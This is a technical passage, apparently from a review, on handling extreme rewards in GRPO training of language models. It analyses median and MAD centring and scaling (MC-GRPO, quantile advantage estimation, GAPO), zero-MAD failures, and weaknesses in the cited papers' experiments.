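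A real run has no clean version to compare with, so the developer has to decide which responses belong to $H$. One option is to exclude rewards more than 2.5 scaled MADs from the median, where a scaled MAD is 1.4826 times the MAD. In the example group this excludes only the 9.0, which is 26 scaled MADs away. The developer can then divide the SD of the remaining rewards by the SD of the whole group. Here the ratio is 0.2/2.586, or 0.077, so the advantages of the seven remaining responses differ only 7.7% as much as they would in a group of their own. The share of groups with a ratio below one half is a reasonable summary of how much of the run is affected. Exclusions should also take account of the results of the rescoring and reading, because low contrast among mediocre responses is acceptable when the extreme response really is much better.

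### Counting sign flips

The fourth check counts sign flips. It requires extra sampling because the reference sign comes from a much larger group. Kim drew 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts and took 20 random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 rollouts from them. The flip rate is the share of rollouts whose sign relative to the subset's centre disagrees with the reference sign from all 128. Across three pairings of a model with a mathematics dataset, the rate was highest with two and four rollouts. Using the median instead of the mean as the centre lowered the rate, most of all at those sizes.

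With two rollouts, the median and the mean are the same number, so the choice of centre can't explain that difference. The two flip rates would have to be identical if they were calculated on the same subsets with the same reference signs. Something else must differ between the calculations, perhaps an extra rollout for the median, as in Kim's training method, or a different reference. The paper doesn't specify whether the mean or the median of the 128 rewards defines the reference sign, or how it counts advantages of zero.

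The flip rate could depend entirely on whether an advantage of zero counts as a flip. Kim's accuracy reward for competition problems is 2 or 0. If this was the only reward, the mean of any group with both right and wrong answers lies between 0 and 2, so right answers always have positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones. The mean can then never reverse a sign, and the only possible disagreements come from groups in which all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. For a prompt that the model solves 70% of the time, all rewards are equal in 58% of pairs but only 6% of groups of eight. Counting zeros as flips would therefore produce a flip rate that is high at two rollouts and falls quickly as groups get larger, even without outliers. With the median as the centre, the right answers in a group of three right and one wrong have advantages of zero, which count as either three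 flips or none. Kim also describes a format reward of 1 for some problems, and adding it would make real reversals possible.

Graded rewards produce flips even when none of them is extreme. Suppose the rewards are normal and the centre is the mean of $k$ rollouts. A reward's distance from the true mean and its distance from the group's mean then have a correlation of $\sqrt{1-1/k}$, and two normal variables with that correlation have opposite signs with probability

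$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is 25% for two rollouts, 16.7% for four and 11.5% for eight. A measured flip rate near these values is not a sign of extreme rewards.

A count of sign flips would be more informative with the same subsets for every centre, a stated reference, zeros reported separately, and each flip weighted by the size of its reference advantage. In the example group, with the clean version as the reference, a last reward just above 2.0 reverses one of the eight signs, but that response accounts for only 3% of the total size of the reference advantages. A last reward of 9.0 reverses three signs, and those responses account for 28%.

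In Kim's injection experiment, reversing a random 5% of the advantage signs lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 4 points, but this result can't be used to predict the accuracy lost from a given number of flips in another run. Random reversals hit large advantages as often as small ones, and they also scramble the order of the responses. In the clean group, reversing the sign for the reward of 1.5 gives it an advantage of −1.09, the same as the reward of 1.0. A shifted mean moves all advantages in the group by the same amount, so a better response still has a higher advantage than a worse one. If both kinds of flip were equally harmful, any run with graded rewards and eight rollouts would lose far more than 4 points to ordinary sampling. The paper also mentions no repeated runs, so part of the loss could be chance.

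Sign flips belong last on the list because they take the most work to measure and are less informative than the clean contrast about what the optimiser can still learn from a group.

### Evidence that training tolerates noise

In some experiments, training still worked with far more than 5% noise. Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with real unit tests, but corrupted the results for some groups. Each group had a fixed probability of having all its test results inverted, with passes becoming failures and failures becoming passes. Without noise, the model scored 89.0% on 90 validation problems, averaged over two late evaluations. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average stayed within 1 point of that, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs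 from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training tolerates this noise because the correct groups outweigh the inverted ones. Inverting all test results in a group changes each reward from $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If a share $p$ of groups is inverted, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. At 20% noise that factor is 0.6, so the average update is smaller but still points in the right direction. This explanation does not extend to extreme rewards. An extreme reward makes the advantages of the other responses in its group nearly equal, and averaging over many groups doesn't restore the lost differences.

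Noise in individual responses resembles the extreme-reward problem more closely than whole-group noise does, and it lowered the peak score more. When the researchers inverted each response's results independently with a probability of 10%, the peak score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole-group noise at the same rate and 90.0% for clean training. The order was the same for a second model, GLM4 9B, though the individual-noise results in these comparisons come from only one or two runs. At a rate of 10%, more than half of all groups of eight contain at least one inverted response, and where the others agree, its reward is the extreme one. The experiments show that the structure of the noise matters as well as its rate, but every reward lay between −0.25 and 1, so they did not test anything like a reward of 9.0 among rewards of about 1.

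Findings in the wider literature are mixed on whether noisy rewards harm training. Plesner and colleagues cite a study in which Qwen models learned mathematics from incorrect rewards, and a rebuttal that found noise harmful.

Wu (2025) reports in *It Takes Two* that GRPO with two rollouts per prompt performs on par with GRPO with sixteen, using an eighth of the rollouts and over 70% less training time. This conflicts with the idea that errors in a small group's mean ruin training. In Kim's results for ordinary GRPO, however, going from eight rollouts to two lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 points across all five pairings of model and dataset. The two-rollout runs took 25% to 30% of the time and used far fewer responses, so less training data may explain part of the drop.

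Neither result shows that larger groups tolerate extreme rewards, because normalising a pair discards the size of the gap between its two rewards, and a pair has no other responses whose differences an extreme reward could shrink. But if Wu's finding holds for learned rewards, groups of two are an easy fix when a reward model ranks responses well but gives some of them extreme scores.

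## Centring on the median

Replacing the group's mean with its median is the simplest way to stop one extreme reward from shifting the centre. Kim proposed this in January 2026 as MC-GRPO (Median-Centered Group Relative Policy Optimization), for training runs limited to a few rollouts per prompt.

### How MC-GRPO works

For a nominal group size $G$, MC-GRPO samples $G+1$ responses, subtracts the median reward from each reward, and divides by the rewards' MAD. When $G$ is even, $G+1$ is odd, so at least one response has exactly the median reward and an advantage of zero. MC-GRPO drops one such response before computing gradients, so each prompt contributes $G$ responses to the update, as in ordinary GRPO.

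With $G=4$ and five rewards, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Reward | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.40 | 2.00 |
| Reward minus median | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| MC-GRPO advantage | −1.00 | −0.33 | dropped | 1.00 | 26 |

The median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.3. Centring on the median restores the signs of the ordinary responses' advantages, and dividing by the MAD restores the differences between them, but the extreme response gets a weight of 26.

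Kim shows that dropping a response with zero advantage doesn't change the reward part of the gradient. The derivation leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which applies to every response regardless of its advantage. Kim's runs used that penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, so dropping a response also removed its share of the penalty, though this should matter little. The extra rollout typically made training take 6% to 26% longer.

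### What the median does by itself

Replacing only the mean with the median in the example group separates the effect of the centre from that of the scale. The scale is then the root-mean-square distance from the median, the direct counterpart of the SD. The median is 1.25, the same as in the clean group, and the scale is 2.747.

| Centre and scale | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.3 | Reward 1.5 | Reward 9.0 |
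|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, SD | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 2.64 |
| Median, root-mean-square distance | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 2.82 |

The responses with rewards of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 have positive advantages again. But the gap between the advantages for 0.9 and 1.5 is only 0.22, slightly less than the 0.23 under GRPO and far below the 2.62 in the clean group. The extreme response also gains a little weight, because the limit of its advantage is now $\sqrt{G}$ instead of $\sqrt{G-1}$.

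Recovering the signs matters less than it seems to. With the scale held fixed, changing the centre adds the same number to every advantage in the group. If that number doesn't depend on the response whose advantage it is added to, it doesn't change the average update, for the reason given earlier for subtracting a baseline. A better centre then reduces only the noise in the update.

The possible reduction is easy to calculate. Suppose that each response's baseline is the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards and that the lengths of the responses' gradients are unrelated to their rewards. If the rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have variance

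$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{G-1}\right) = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma^2$$

If the developer knew the true mean reward for the prompt, the variance would be $\sigma^2$. Knowing the centre exactly would therefore remove $1/G$ of the variance, which is half for two rollouts, an eighth for eight and less than 2% for 64. This holds for heavy-tailed rewards too, as long as their variance is finite. Any benefit from a better estimate of the centre should thus be largest in very small groups, but those are also the groups where the median can differ least from the mean.

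Median-centred advantages also no longer sum to zero. In the example group they add up to 2.69, almost all of it from the extreme response. In general the sum is $G(\text{mean} - \text{median})/\text{scale}$. It is positive when the long tail is on the high side and negative when the tail is on the low side, as it was for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues sampled. For mildly skewed data, the mean and the median differ by roughly a sixth of the skewness, measured in SDs. For the most skewed of these prompts, that is about an eighth of an SD, so the average advantage would be about −0.12. The effect is small but appears in every such group, even those with no extreme reward.

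### The response's own reward in the median

Including each response's own reward in the centre is harmless for the mean, but for the median it changes what training optimises.

When one response's reward rises slightly, its centred reward (its reward minus the group's median) rises by the same amount, unless that response is itself the median. In that case the median rises with it and its advantage stays at zero. Averaged over many groups, the centred reward therefore rises by the increase in reward multiplied by the probability that the response isn't the median. The probability that a response is the median is close to zero if it lies far out in a tail. For a response in the middle of the distribution, it is 50% in a group of three, 37.5% in a group of five and 27% in a group of nine.

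Centring on the median understates differences among middling responses relative to those in the tails, by up to half in a group of three. This is odd for a method meant to reduce the influence of extreme rewards.

A leave-one-out median, the median of the *other* rewards in the group, removes this bias because it doesn't depend on the response's own reward. In the example group, this median is 1.3 for the four lowest responses and 1.2 for the four highest. Before scaling, the weights run from −0.4 for the reward of 0.9 to 0.3 for the reward of 1.5, except for the extreme response, which gets 7.8. Dividing by a scale that includes the response's own reward brings some bias back.

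An update is unbiased here if its average follows the average reward, which includes the reward model's errors. A developer who believes the 9.0 is an error doesn't want an unbiased update, and will have to limit the weight of 7.8 in some other way.

For each response in a group of three, the median of the other two rewards is also their mean, so a leave-one-out MC-GRPO with $G=2$ would be ordinary mean-centring, apart from the scale. Any effect of using the median instead of the mean in groups of three therefore comes from including each response's own reward in the baseline.

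### Ties and right-or-wrong rewards

Kim's description assumes that exactly one response lies at the median. With coarse rewards, several often do, and all of them get zero advantage. In a group of nine with right-or-wrong rewards, either the right or the wrong answers form a majority, and the median is the majority's reward. If two of the nine are right, only those two affect the update. If seven are right, training makes the two wrong answers less likely, and the right ones contribute nothing. The MAD is zero in both cases, so MC-GRPO needs a safeguard against dividing by zero.

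To work out how informative such updates are with three rollouts, suppose that a prompt's answers are right with probability $p$, that $q = 1-p$, and that the responses' gradients have equal lengths and unrelated directions. A mixed group occurs with probability $3pq$, compared with $2pq$ for a pair, so the third rollout alone makes 50% more groups useful. The table gives the squared length of the average update divided by the average squared noise, relative to GRPO with two rollouts.

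| Method | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 80% | $p$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rollouts, mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three rollouts, mean, all kept | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Three rollouts, mean, smallest advantage dropped | 1.35 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Three rollouts, median | 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.46 |

The median row is $3(p^2+q^2)^2$. With three rollouts, the median beats the mean by this measure only when the model succeeds more than about 90% or less than about 10% of the time. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, the median does worse than a plain pair because it throws away the two majority responses in every mixed group.

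*Quantile Advantage Estimation* makes this selectivity its aim. It replaces the mean with the group's $K$-quantile, the smallest reward with at least a share $K$ of the group's rewards at or below it, and keeps the SD as the scale. With rewards of 0 and 1, the centre is 0 if the share of right answers is at most $1-K$, and only right answers then have a non-zero advantage. Above that share, the centre is 1 and only wrong answers have a non-zero advantage. With the default of $K=0.4$, the threshold is 60% right answers, and about 80% of responses have an advantage of zero.

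The purpose is to control the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible outputs. If entropy falls too low, the model stops exploring, and if it rises too high, training becomes unstable. The paper attributes both problems to the mean baseline, which it describes as penalising competent responses when there are reward outliers. But its rewards are only 0 and 1, so a response below the group's mean is always a wrong answer, and the "outliers" are right answers to hard problems.

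The effect on the average update is also smaller than the description suggests. In a group of eight with two right answers, GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. With the quantile centre, they get 2.31 and 0. The gap between right and wrong answers is 2.31 in both cases, because the quantile version adds 0.58 to every advantage. As long as the sampled success rate is close to the true one, the two methods have the same average gradient at the first step after sampling. They differ in noise, in how PPO's clipping acts on later steps, and in groups near the switch.

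This also weakens the paper's theoretical guarantee that the quantile centre gives the smallest one-step change in entropy on hard prompts and the largest on easy ones. The proof starts from a formula in which the score (logit) of each possible response changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the baseline. For a softmax policy, the exact average gradient also subtracts the mean of this difference over all responses, so the baseline cancels and every constant baseline gives the same average change in entropy.

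In training runs on mathematics problems, entropy stayed lower and steadier with the quantile centre than with the mean. The researchers combined the quantile centre with four existing recipes and tested on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. Single-attempt accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The largest gain was for an 8-billion-parameter model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), from 39.7% to 48.2%. On the 2025 exam, the same pair of runs differed by only 2.2 points. Each exam has 30 problems, and the researchers don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so the 8.5-point gain may not be typical.

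Setting $K$ to 0.8 drove entropy and response length up, and accuracy levelled off early, while 0.2 gave stable training but limited gains. The researchers recommend 0.4 when entropy is high and 0.6 when it is low. These values lie on either side of the median, so *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (ICLR 2026) is better evidence for a tuned quantile than for the median itself.

### MC-GRPO's results

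Kim ran training on five combinations of model and mathematics dataset and compared each method with its median-centred version. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, MC-GRPO raised accuracy from 78.92% to 83.54% with two rollouts, from 81.34% to 84.01% with four, and from 84.53% to 84.60% with eight.

Kim repeated the comparison with two variants of GRPO. DAPO adds several changes, including a higher upper limit for the probability ratio, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the SD. Averaged over the five pairings, the gains in percentage points were as follows:

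| Method that received the median | Two rollouts | Four rollouts | Eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| DAPO | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The Dr. GRPO row is the most useful for judging the centre because Kim applied no normalisation there, so the median was the only change apart from the extra rollout. The average gains were larger than with the MAD at two and eight rollouts and about the same at four, so the MAD doesn't seem to explain MC-GRPO's results. The gains shrink as group size increases, which fits the argument that a better centre matters less in larger groups. At eight rollouts, a common size, the average gain over GRPO is under one point.

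The median does better in 44 of the 45 individual comparisons and loses the other by 0.1 points. Such a consistent pattern is hard to attribute to chance in the evaluations, but it could have a cause other than robustness, most obviously the extra rollout.

Kim tested whether the extra sample explained MC-GRPO's gain on Qwen3-1.7B, using a control that sampled $G+1$ responses, centred them on the mean and dropped the one with the smallest advantage. With two rollouts, the control reached 79.68%, against 78.92% for plain GRPO and 83.54% for MC-GRPO. With four and eight rollouts, it scored 80.36% and 83.25%, both below plain GRPO. Taken at face value, these results show that the extra sample did not cause the gain.

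The control is not quite fair. MC-GRPO drops a response whose advantage is zero, whereas the control drops one whose advantage is usually nonzero, so its remaining advantages no longer sum to zero. A control that kept all $G+1$ responses would be more convincing. Still, under right-or-wrong rewards, the calculation for three rollouts predicts that even this control should beat the median at a success rate of 80%, yet the control lost by almost four points. The GSM8K reward has a third level (2 for an exact match, 1.5 for an answer that is numerically equal but written differently), which may explain the discrepancy. If it doesn't, the calculation leaves out something important or the runs differed in some other way.

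One such difference may be the number of rollouts. In the main results, Kim labels the two-rollout runs on GSM8K "3+1" and those on the other dataset "2+1". The control's table repeats the 83.54% result but labels it "2+1". If the run sampled four responses, it had one more than the control. At a success rate of 70%, sampling four responses gives 1.8 times as many useful groups as sampling a pair. An even group has no single middle response, so the paper's rule wouldn't determine which two to drop. The training times don't show which label is correct, because the increases over GRPO are similar under both.

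The size of the test sets limits how much any single comparison can show. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two independent accuracies near 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the gain of 4.6 points is three times that. Math-500 has only 500 problems, which gives a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points, and none of the gains over GRPO there reaches twice its standard error. The models answered the same problems, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but it would need the results for each problem. These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, and Kim mentions no repeated runs.

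Accuracy on the 500 problems in Math-500 must be a multiple of 0.2% in a single evaluation, but several reported values, such as 70.15% and 65.01%, are not. They may be averages over several evaluations. Kim also describes the models as trained on Math-500, which is normally a test set, so it isn't clear whether they were tested on problems they hadn't seen.

The transfer tests used problems from harder competitions. After training on Math-500 with two rollouts, MC-GRPO scored 23.33% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.66% for GRPO. With four rollouts, the scores were 20.00% and 13.33%. On 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, MC-GRPO scored 72.5% and GRPO 67.5% with either number of rollouts. Each gain amounts to two more problems solved. The standard error of a single score is about 7 points on either test, so the results are compatible with no improvement in transfer.

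A further experiment added a format reward to the accuracy reward, making the setup closer to the mixed rewards of preference fine-tuning. Its results can't be used as evidence, because the caption describes all the numbers as placeholders awaiting actual results. The GRPO score for four rollouts, 81.34%, is also identical to the score in the main experiment, which used a different reward.

The tables omit the models' scores before training. This matters most with two rollouts, where a 4-point gap could mean that MC-GRPO learned more or that GRPO made an already capable model worse. Kim's main claim, that median-centring brings two rollouts within 1% of eight, holds strictly for two of the five pairings with GRPO. For the other three, the gap is 1.06 to 1.98 points.

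Kim acknowledges that the study covers only rule-based mathematics rewards, and that it is unclear whether the gains carry over to learned reward models or human preferences.

### Centring on the densest rewards

GAPO (Group Adaptive Policy Optimization), the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for code editing, uses graded rewards, so it is closer to the preference case. It looks for the part of the group where rewards are most concentrated and centres on the median of that part. The algorithm sorts the rewards, slides a window over them that covers a fixed share $\tau$ of the group, and keeps the narrowest window. The default share is one half, or four rewards out of eight. If $Q$ is the median of the rewards in that window, the advantage is

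$$A_i = \frac{r_i - Q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j}(r_j - Q)^2}}$$

Like the plain median, GAPO can't restore the contrast, because its scale is still a root-mean-square distance that includes the extreme reward.

The centre is also less stable than the median in a small group. In the example group, every window of four ordinary rewards is 0.3 wide. In exact arithmetic, the published algorithm keeps the first of these, from 0.9 to 1.2, so the centre is 1.05. The responses with rewards of 1.1 and 1.2 then get positive advantages, although both rewards are below the clean group's mean. Real rewards are rarely spaced so evenly, but small chance differences in spacing can move the window in the same way.

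For code editing, the method often behaves like the quantile centre. If at least four of eight responses match the user's edit exactly, the narrowest window normally contains only exact matches. The centre is then their reward of 1, so they all get an advantage of zero.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Tencent and Chinese universities, trained nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 51,844 editing tasks collected from Tencent programmers. GAPO raised the share of exact matches over GRPO for all nine, by 0.53 to 4.35 percentage points and by 2.1 on average. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 40.05% to 44.40%. For the eight models also trained with DAPO, GAPO added 0.61 to 2.32 points. In the abstract of the paper's final version, from January 2026, they also report a gain of up to 5.30 points on tasks from outside the training domain.

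According to the November 2025 version, these results are averages over three trials, which makes them more reliable than single runs, but the table doesn't report the spread between trials. Other choices also had much larger effects. For DeepSeek-Coder, GRPO scored 23.32% and DAPO 41.09%, a difference four times GAPO's best gain.

An ablation in the same paper keeps GAPO's centre $Q$ but divides by the ordinary SD, so it bears directly on whether the centre matters.

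| Exact matches (%), Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.69 | 40.05 | 42.64 |
| Centre $Q$, ordinary SD | 39.42 | 40.23 | 44.43 |
| Centre $Q$, root-mean-square distance from $Q$ | 42.70 | 44.40 | 46.25 |

Changing only the centre had almost no effect on the two smaller models' scores, but with DAPO it lowered both, by about 1.4 and 1 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the new centre adds noise by shifting the advantages, but the full method has exactly the same shift in its numerator.

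Within a group, the advantages in the last two rows of the table differ only by a common factor, which depends on how far $Q$ lies from the mean. If one response of eight is an exact match and the other seven have similar low rewards, the full method makes every advantage about 6% smaller. If half are exact matches and the other half share one lower reward, the reduction is 29%. The full method therefore reduces the weight of evenly split groups more than it does for groups with a single exact match. All of its improvement over the middle row must come from such reweighting between groups or from differences between runs, not from better comparisons among the responses to a prompt.

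One of the window-size tests is in effect a test of the plain median, though the paper doesn't discuss this. With eight rollouts and $\tau$ at 0.9, the window has to cover all eight rewards, so $Q$ is the median of the group. This run had learning curves similar to the default's, though PPO's clipping took effect more often. Searching for the densest interval therefore appears to add little accuracy over an ordinary median.

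With $\tau$ at 0.1, the window covers a single reward. All such windows have zero width, and the published algorithm keeps the first, which is the lowest reward in the group. That run therefore centred every group on its lowest reward and never gave a response a negative advantage. It reached lower accuracy than the default, but its training was the most stable of the three.

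## Scaling by the MAD, and what to do when it is zero

A better centre corrects the signs of the ordinary responses' advantages, but the SD is still inflated. Replacing the SD with the MAD addresses this. The usual formula subtracts the median and divides by 1.4826 times the MAD.

### The example group under the median and the MAD

The example group has a median of 1.25. The sorted distances from it are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35 and 7.75. The two middle distances average 0.20, so the scale is 0.297.

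| Centre and scale | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.3 | Reward 1.5 | Reward 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, SD | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 2.64 |
| Median, 1.4826 × MAD | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 26.1 |

Scaling by the MAD increases the gap between the advantages for 0.9 and 1.5 from 0.23 to 2.02. This fully restores the gap that MAD scaling gives in the clean group, which has the same median and MAD and therefore the same advantages for these seven responses. GRPO's gap in the clean group was larger, at 2.62, only because the SD of evenly spaced rewards is smaller than 1.4826 times their MAD.

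The factor 1.4826 matters little. Kim's formula omits it, which would make every advantage 48% larger. Kim trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent typical size, so a factor common to all advantages mostly cancels. Omitting the factor still strengthens the reward term relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

A scale is one number for the whole group, so changing it multiplies all the group's advantages by the same factor. With the median as the centre, the extreme response's advantage is about 13 times the gap between the advantages for rewards of 0.9 and 1.5, whether the scale is the MAD or the root-mean-square distance. The choice of scale changes only the group's weight relative to the other prompts in the batch. With the MAD, the seven ordinary responses keep their normal weight, and the extreme response gets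 roughly ten times the largest advantage that GRPO can give in a group of eight.

Li and colleagues prove that no choice of scale avoids this trade-off. Suppose the centre stays fixed while one reward moves away from it by an ever larger $\Delta$. That response's advantage is its distance from the centre divided by the scale, and the distance grows with $\Delta$. If the scale stays bounded, the advantage grows without limit. Keeping the advantage bounded requires the scale to grow too, which shrinks the advantages of all the other responses to zero. Limiting the weight of 26 therefore requires a further operation on the extreme response itself.

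### When more than half the rewards are equal

The MAD is zero exactly when more than half the rewards in a group are equal. If more than half equal $v$, then $v$ fills the middle of the sorted list and is the median. More than half of the distances from the median are then zero, so their median is zero. Conversely, if the MAD is zero, more than half of the distances are zero, so more than half of the rewards equal the median.

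With right-or-wrong rewards, one of the two values has a majority in every odd group and in every even group that isn't split equally. The MAD is therefore zero in all of these. In a group of eight, an equal split occurs 27% of the time when the model solves a prompt half the time, 14% of the time at a success rate of 70%, and less than 1% of the time at 90%. (PyTorch's median function returns the lower of the two middle values in an even group, and with that definition the MAD is zero even for an equal split.)

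The same failure can occur with the more varied grades that judge models give. Suppose a judge grades eight responses 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 6 and 2. The median is 7 and five of the eight distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero too. The formula then divides by whatever small constant the software adds. With the 0.0001 that Lambert's code adds to the SD, the response graded 8 gets an advantage of 10,000, the one graded 6 gets −10,000 and the one graded 2 gets −50,000. GRPO gives these three responses advantages of 0.94, −0.22 and −2.53.

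The SD is zero only when all the rewards are equal. Every distance from the mean is then zero too, so adding a small constant to the denominator makes every advantage zero. The MAD can be zero even when some rewards are far from the median, and the constant added to prevent division by zero then determines the size of the update.

Scores from a learned reward model seldom tie exactly, but they can be nearly equal. If the five grades of 7 were 7.00, 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02, the MAD would be 0.01. A check for a MAD of exactly zero would miss this group, and the advantages for 8 and 2 would be 67 and −338.

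### Groups of three

Kim's method uses groups of three when the nominal group has two. If the rewards are $a < b < c$, the median is $b$ and the distances from it are $b-a$, 0 and $c-b$. The MAD is the median of these distances, which is the smaller of the two gaps. If any two of the three rewards are equal, the MAD is zero.

If three responses have rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9, the gaps from the median are 0.1 and 0.8, and the advantages without the factor 1.4826 are −1, 0 and 8. In a group of three, the response nearer to the median always gets 1 or −1, however close it is, and the one further away gets the larger gap divided by the smaller, with a minus sign if it is below the median. If the middle reward were 1.01 instead of 1.1, the advantages would be −1, 0 and 89, even though the range of the rewards is the same.

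This happens without any outliers. For three normally distributed rewards, a short geometric argument gives the probability that the larger gap is more than $r$ times the smaller one:

$$P(\text{ratio} > r) = \frac{6}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2r+1}$$

The ratio exceeds 8 in 19% of groups, 20 in 8% and 100 in 1.6%. For large $r$, the probability that the ratio exceeds $r$ falls only in proportion to $1/r$, so the average size of the largest advantage is infinite. MAD scaling without a floor or a cap is therefore unsuitable for groups of three, even with a well-behaved reward model.

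Extreme advantages are much rarer in larger groups, because the MAD is tiny only when more than half the rewards nearly coincide. If rewards are normally distributed, the probability of an advantage above $r$ falls as $1/r^2$ in groups of five and as $1/r^4$ in groups of nine, for large $r$.

### Bias and noise from four to sixteen rollouts

Even without near-ties, the MAD is an imprecise measure of spread in small groups. The table shows how much each statistic varies by chance for normally distributed rewards, as implied by the efficiencies from Park and colleagues. Each figure is the statistic's standard deviation as a percentage of its average.

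| Group size | Variation of the MAD between groups | Variation of the SD between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 8 | 41% | 27% |
| 16 | 29% | 18% |

The MAD tends to come out too low in small groups, but this is mostly harmless. If every group has the same size and a reward distribution of roughly the same shape, the bias multiplies all advantages by the same constant. The bias matters when group sizes differ within a run, for example because the software drops failed generations, or when a developer compares runs with different group sizes.

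The noise is more harmful because it gives prompts random weights. In a group of eight whose MAD is one standard deviation below average, all the advantages are about 70% larger than they should be, compared with 37% for the SD. In a run with few extreme rewards, switching to the MAD adds this noise to every group, though few groups need the protection.

### Why a robust scale has to be zero sometimes

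Other robust scales can also be zero when the rewards are not all equal. This is true of any scale that doubles when all distances between the rewards double, as the SD and the MAD do, and that stays bounded however extreme $m$ of the rewards become. Suppose all but $m$ rewards in a group are equal, and the other $m$ are repeatedly moved so that every distance in the group doubles. The scale must double each time but stay bounded, so it must be zero.

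Any scale that stays bounded however extreme one reward becomes is zero when all the other rewards are equal. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens in every group with exactly one correct response.

Each remedy either gives up one of the two properties or withstands fewer extreme rewards. The table applies several of them to the judge's grades. The centre is always the median, so the five responses graded 7 get an advantage of zero.

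| Scale | Value | Grade 8 | Grade 6 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD plus 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | −10,000 | −50,000 |
| MAD with a floor of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −10.0 |
| SD when the MAD is zero | 1.73 | 0.58 | −0.58 | −2.89 |
| Interquartile range / 1.349 | 0.185 | 5.4 | −5.4 | −27.0 |
| Shamos estimator | 1.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −4.8 |

The simplest remedy is to set a floor by using the larger of the scaled MAD and a fixed minimum. *Déjà Cue* (2026), which deals with locating states in the recorded histories of objects, not with language models, uses a floor of 0.001 and notes that this makes the result depend on the units of measurement only where the data are nearly constant. With the judge's grades, this floor would prevent numerical errors, but it would still give the 8 an advantage of 1,000, too large for a reasonable update.

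The floor should be about as large as the smallest difference in reward that matters. For whole-number grades, that might be half a grade or one grade. For a reward model, a developer could log the scaled MADs of a few thousand groups and set the floor at perhaps half of the median non-zero value. When a group's scaled MAD is below the floor, its distances are divided by the floor instead, which limits the amplification of noise when rewards are nearly equal. Dividing by the SD has the same noise problem. The drawback of a floor is that it adds a setting in reward units, which the developer has to revisit whenever the reward changes.

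**Falling back to the SD.** Software can switch to the SD when the MAD is zero. This is safe for right-or-wrong rewards, where it gives nearly the same result as GRPO with a different centre. For graded rewards, the original problem returns in the groups that use the fallback. The response graded 2 reduces the gap in advantage between a 7 and an 8 to 0.58. If it had been graded 7, the SD would have been 0.5 and the gap would have been 2. The fallback also doesn't help with near-ties. Changing a few scores by 0.01 can move the advantage for the 8 from 0.58 to 67, so the fallback needs a floor as well.

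**Skipping the group.** *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026), a paper on forecast errors and safety stock, sets every standardised value to zero when the MAD is zero. For forecast errors, this means that no observation is reported as unusual. In training, the same rule would discard the judge's one 8 and one 2. With right-or-wrong rewards and an odd group size, it would discard every group, so the model would learn nothing from the reward.

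**Pooling over prompts.** Averaging the MADs of many groups reduces their noise and makes an accidental zero unlikely. In one simulation, Park and colleagues drew ten groups of five normal values, averaged the ten bias-corrected estimates of spread, and then shifted a single value by up to 50 SDs. The typical error of the averaged MAD was 19% of the true SD without the shift and 20% with the largest shift. For the averaged SD, the error rose from 12% to 229%. Pooling assumes that all the prompts have a similar spread. It also doesn't help with right-or-wrong rewards in groups of odd size, where every group's MAD is zero and so is the average.

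Li and colleagues also pool estimates of spread, which they use to compute a robust centre. They estimate the spread of each of several blocks of rewards, take the median of these estimates, and restrict it to a preset range. They consider the separate estimates unstable for blocks of two or three values, and then require either an independent pilot estimate or a running value from earlier batches. The same precaution would suit MAD scaling in groups of three or four.

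The **interquartile range** is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted rewards. Dividing it by 1.349 makes it comparable to an SD. In a group of eight with the usual linear interpolation, it withstands one extreme reward, so it is zero when only one response succeeds or only one fails.

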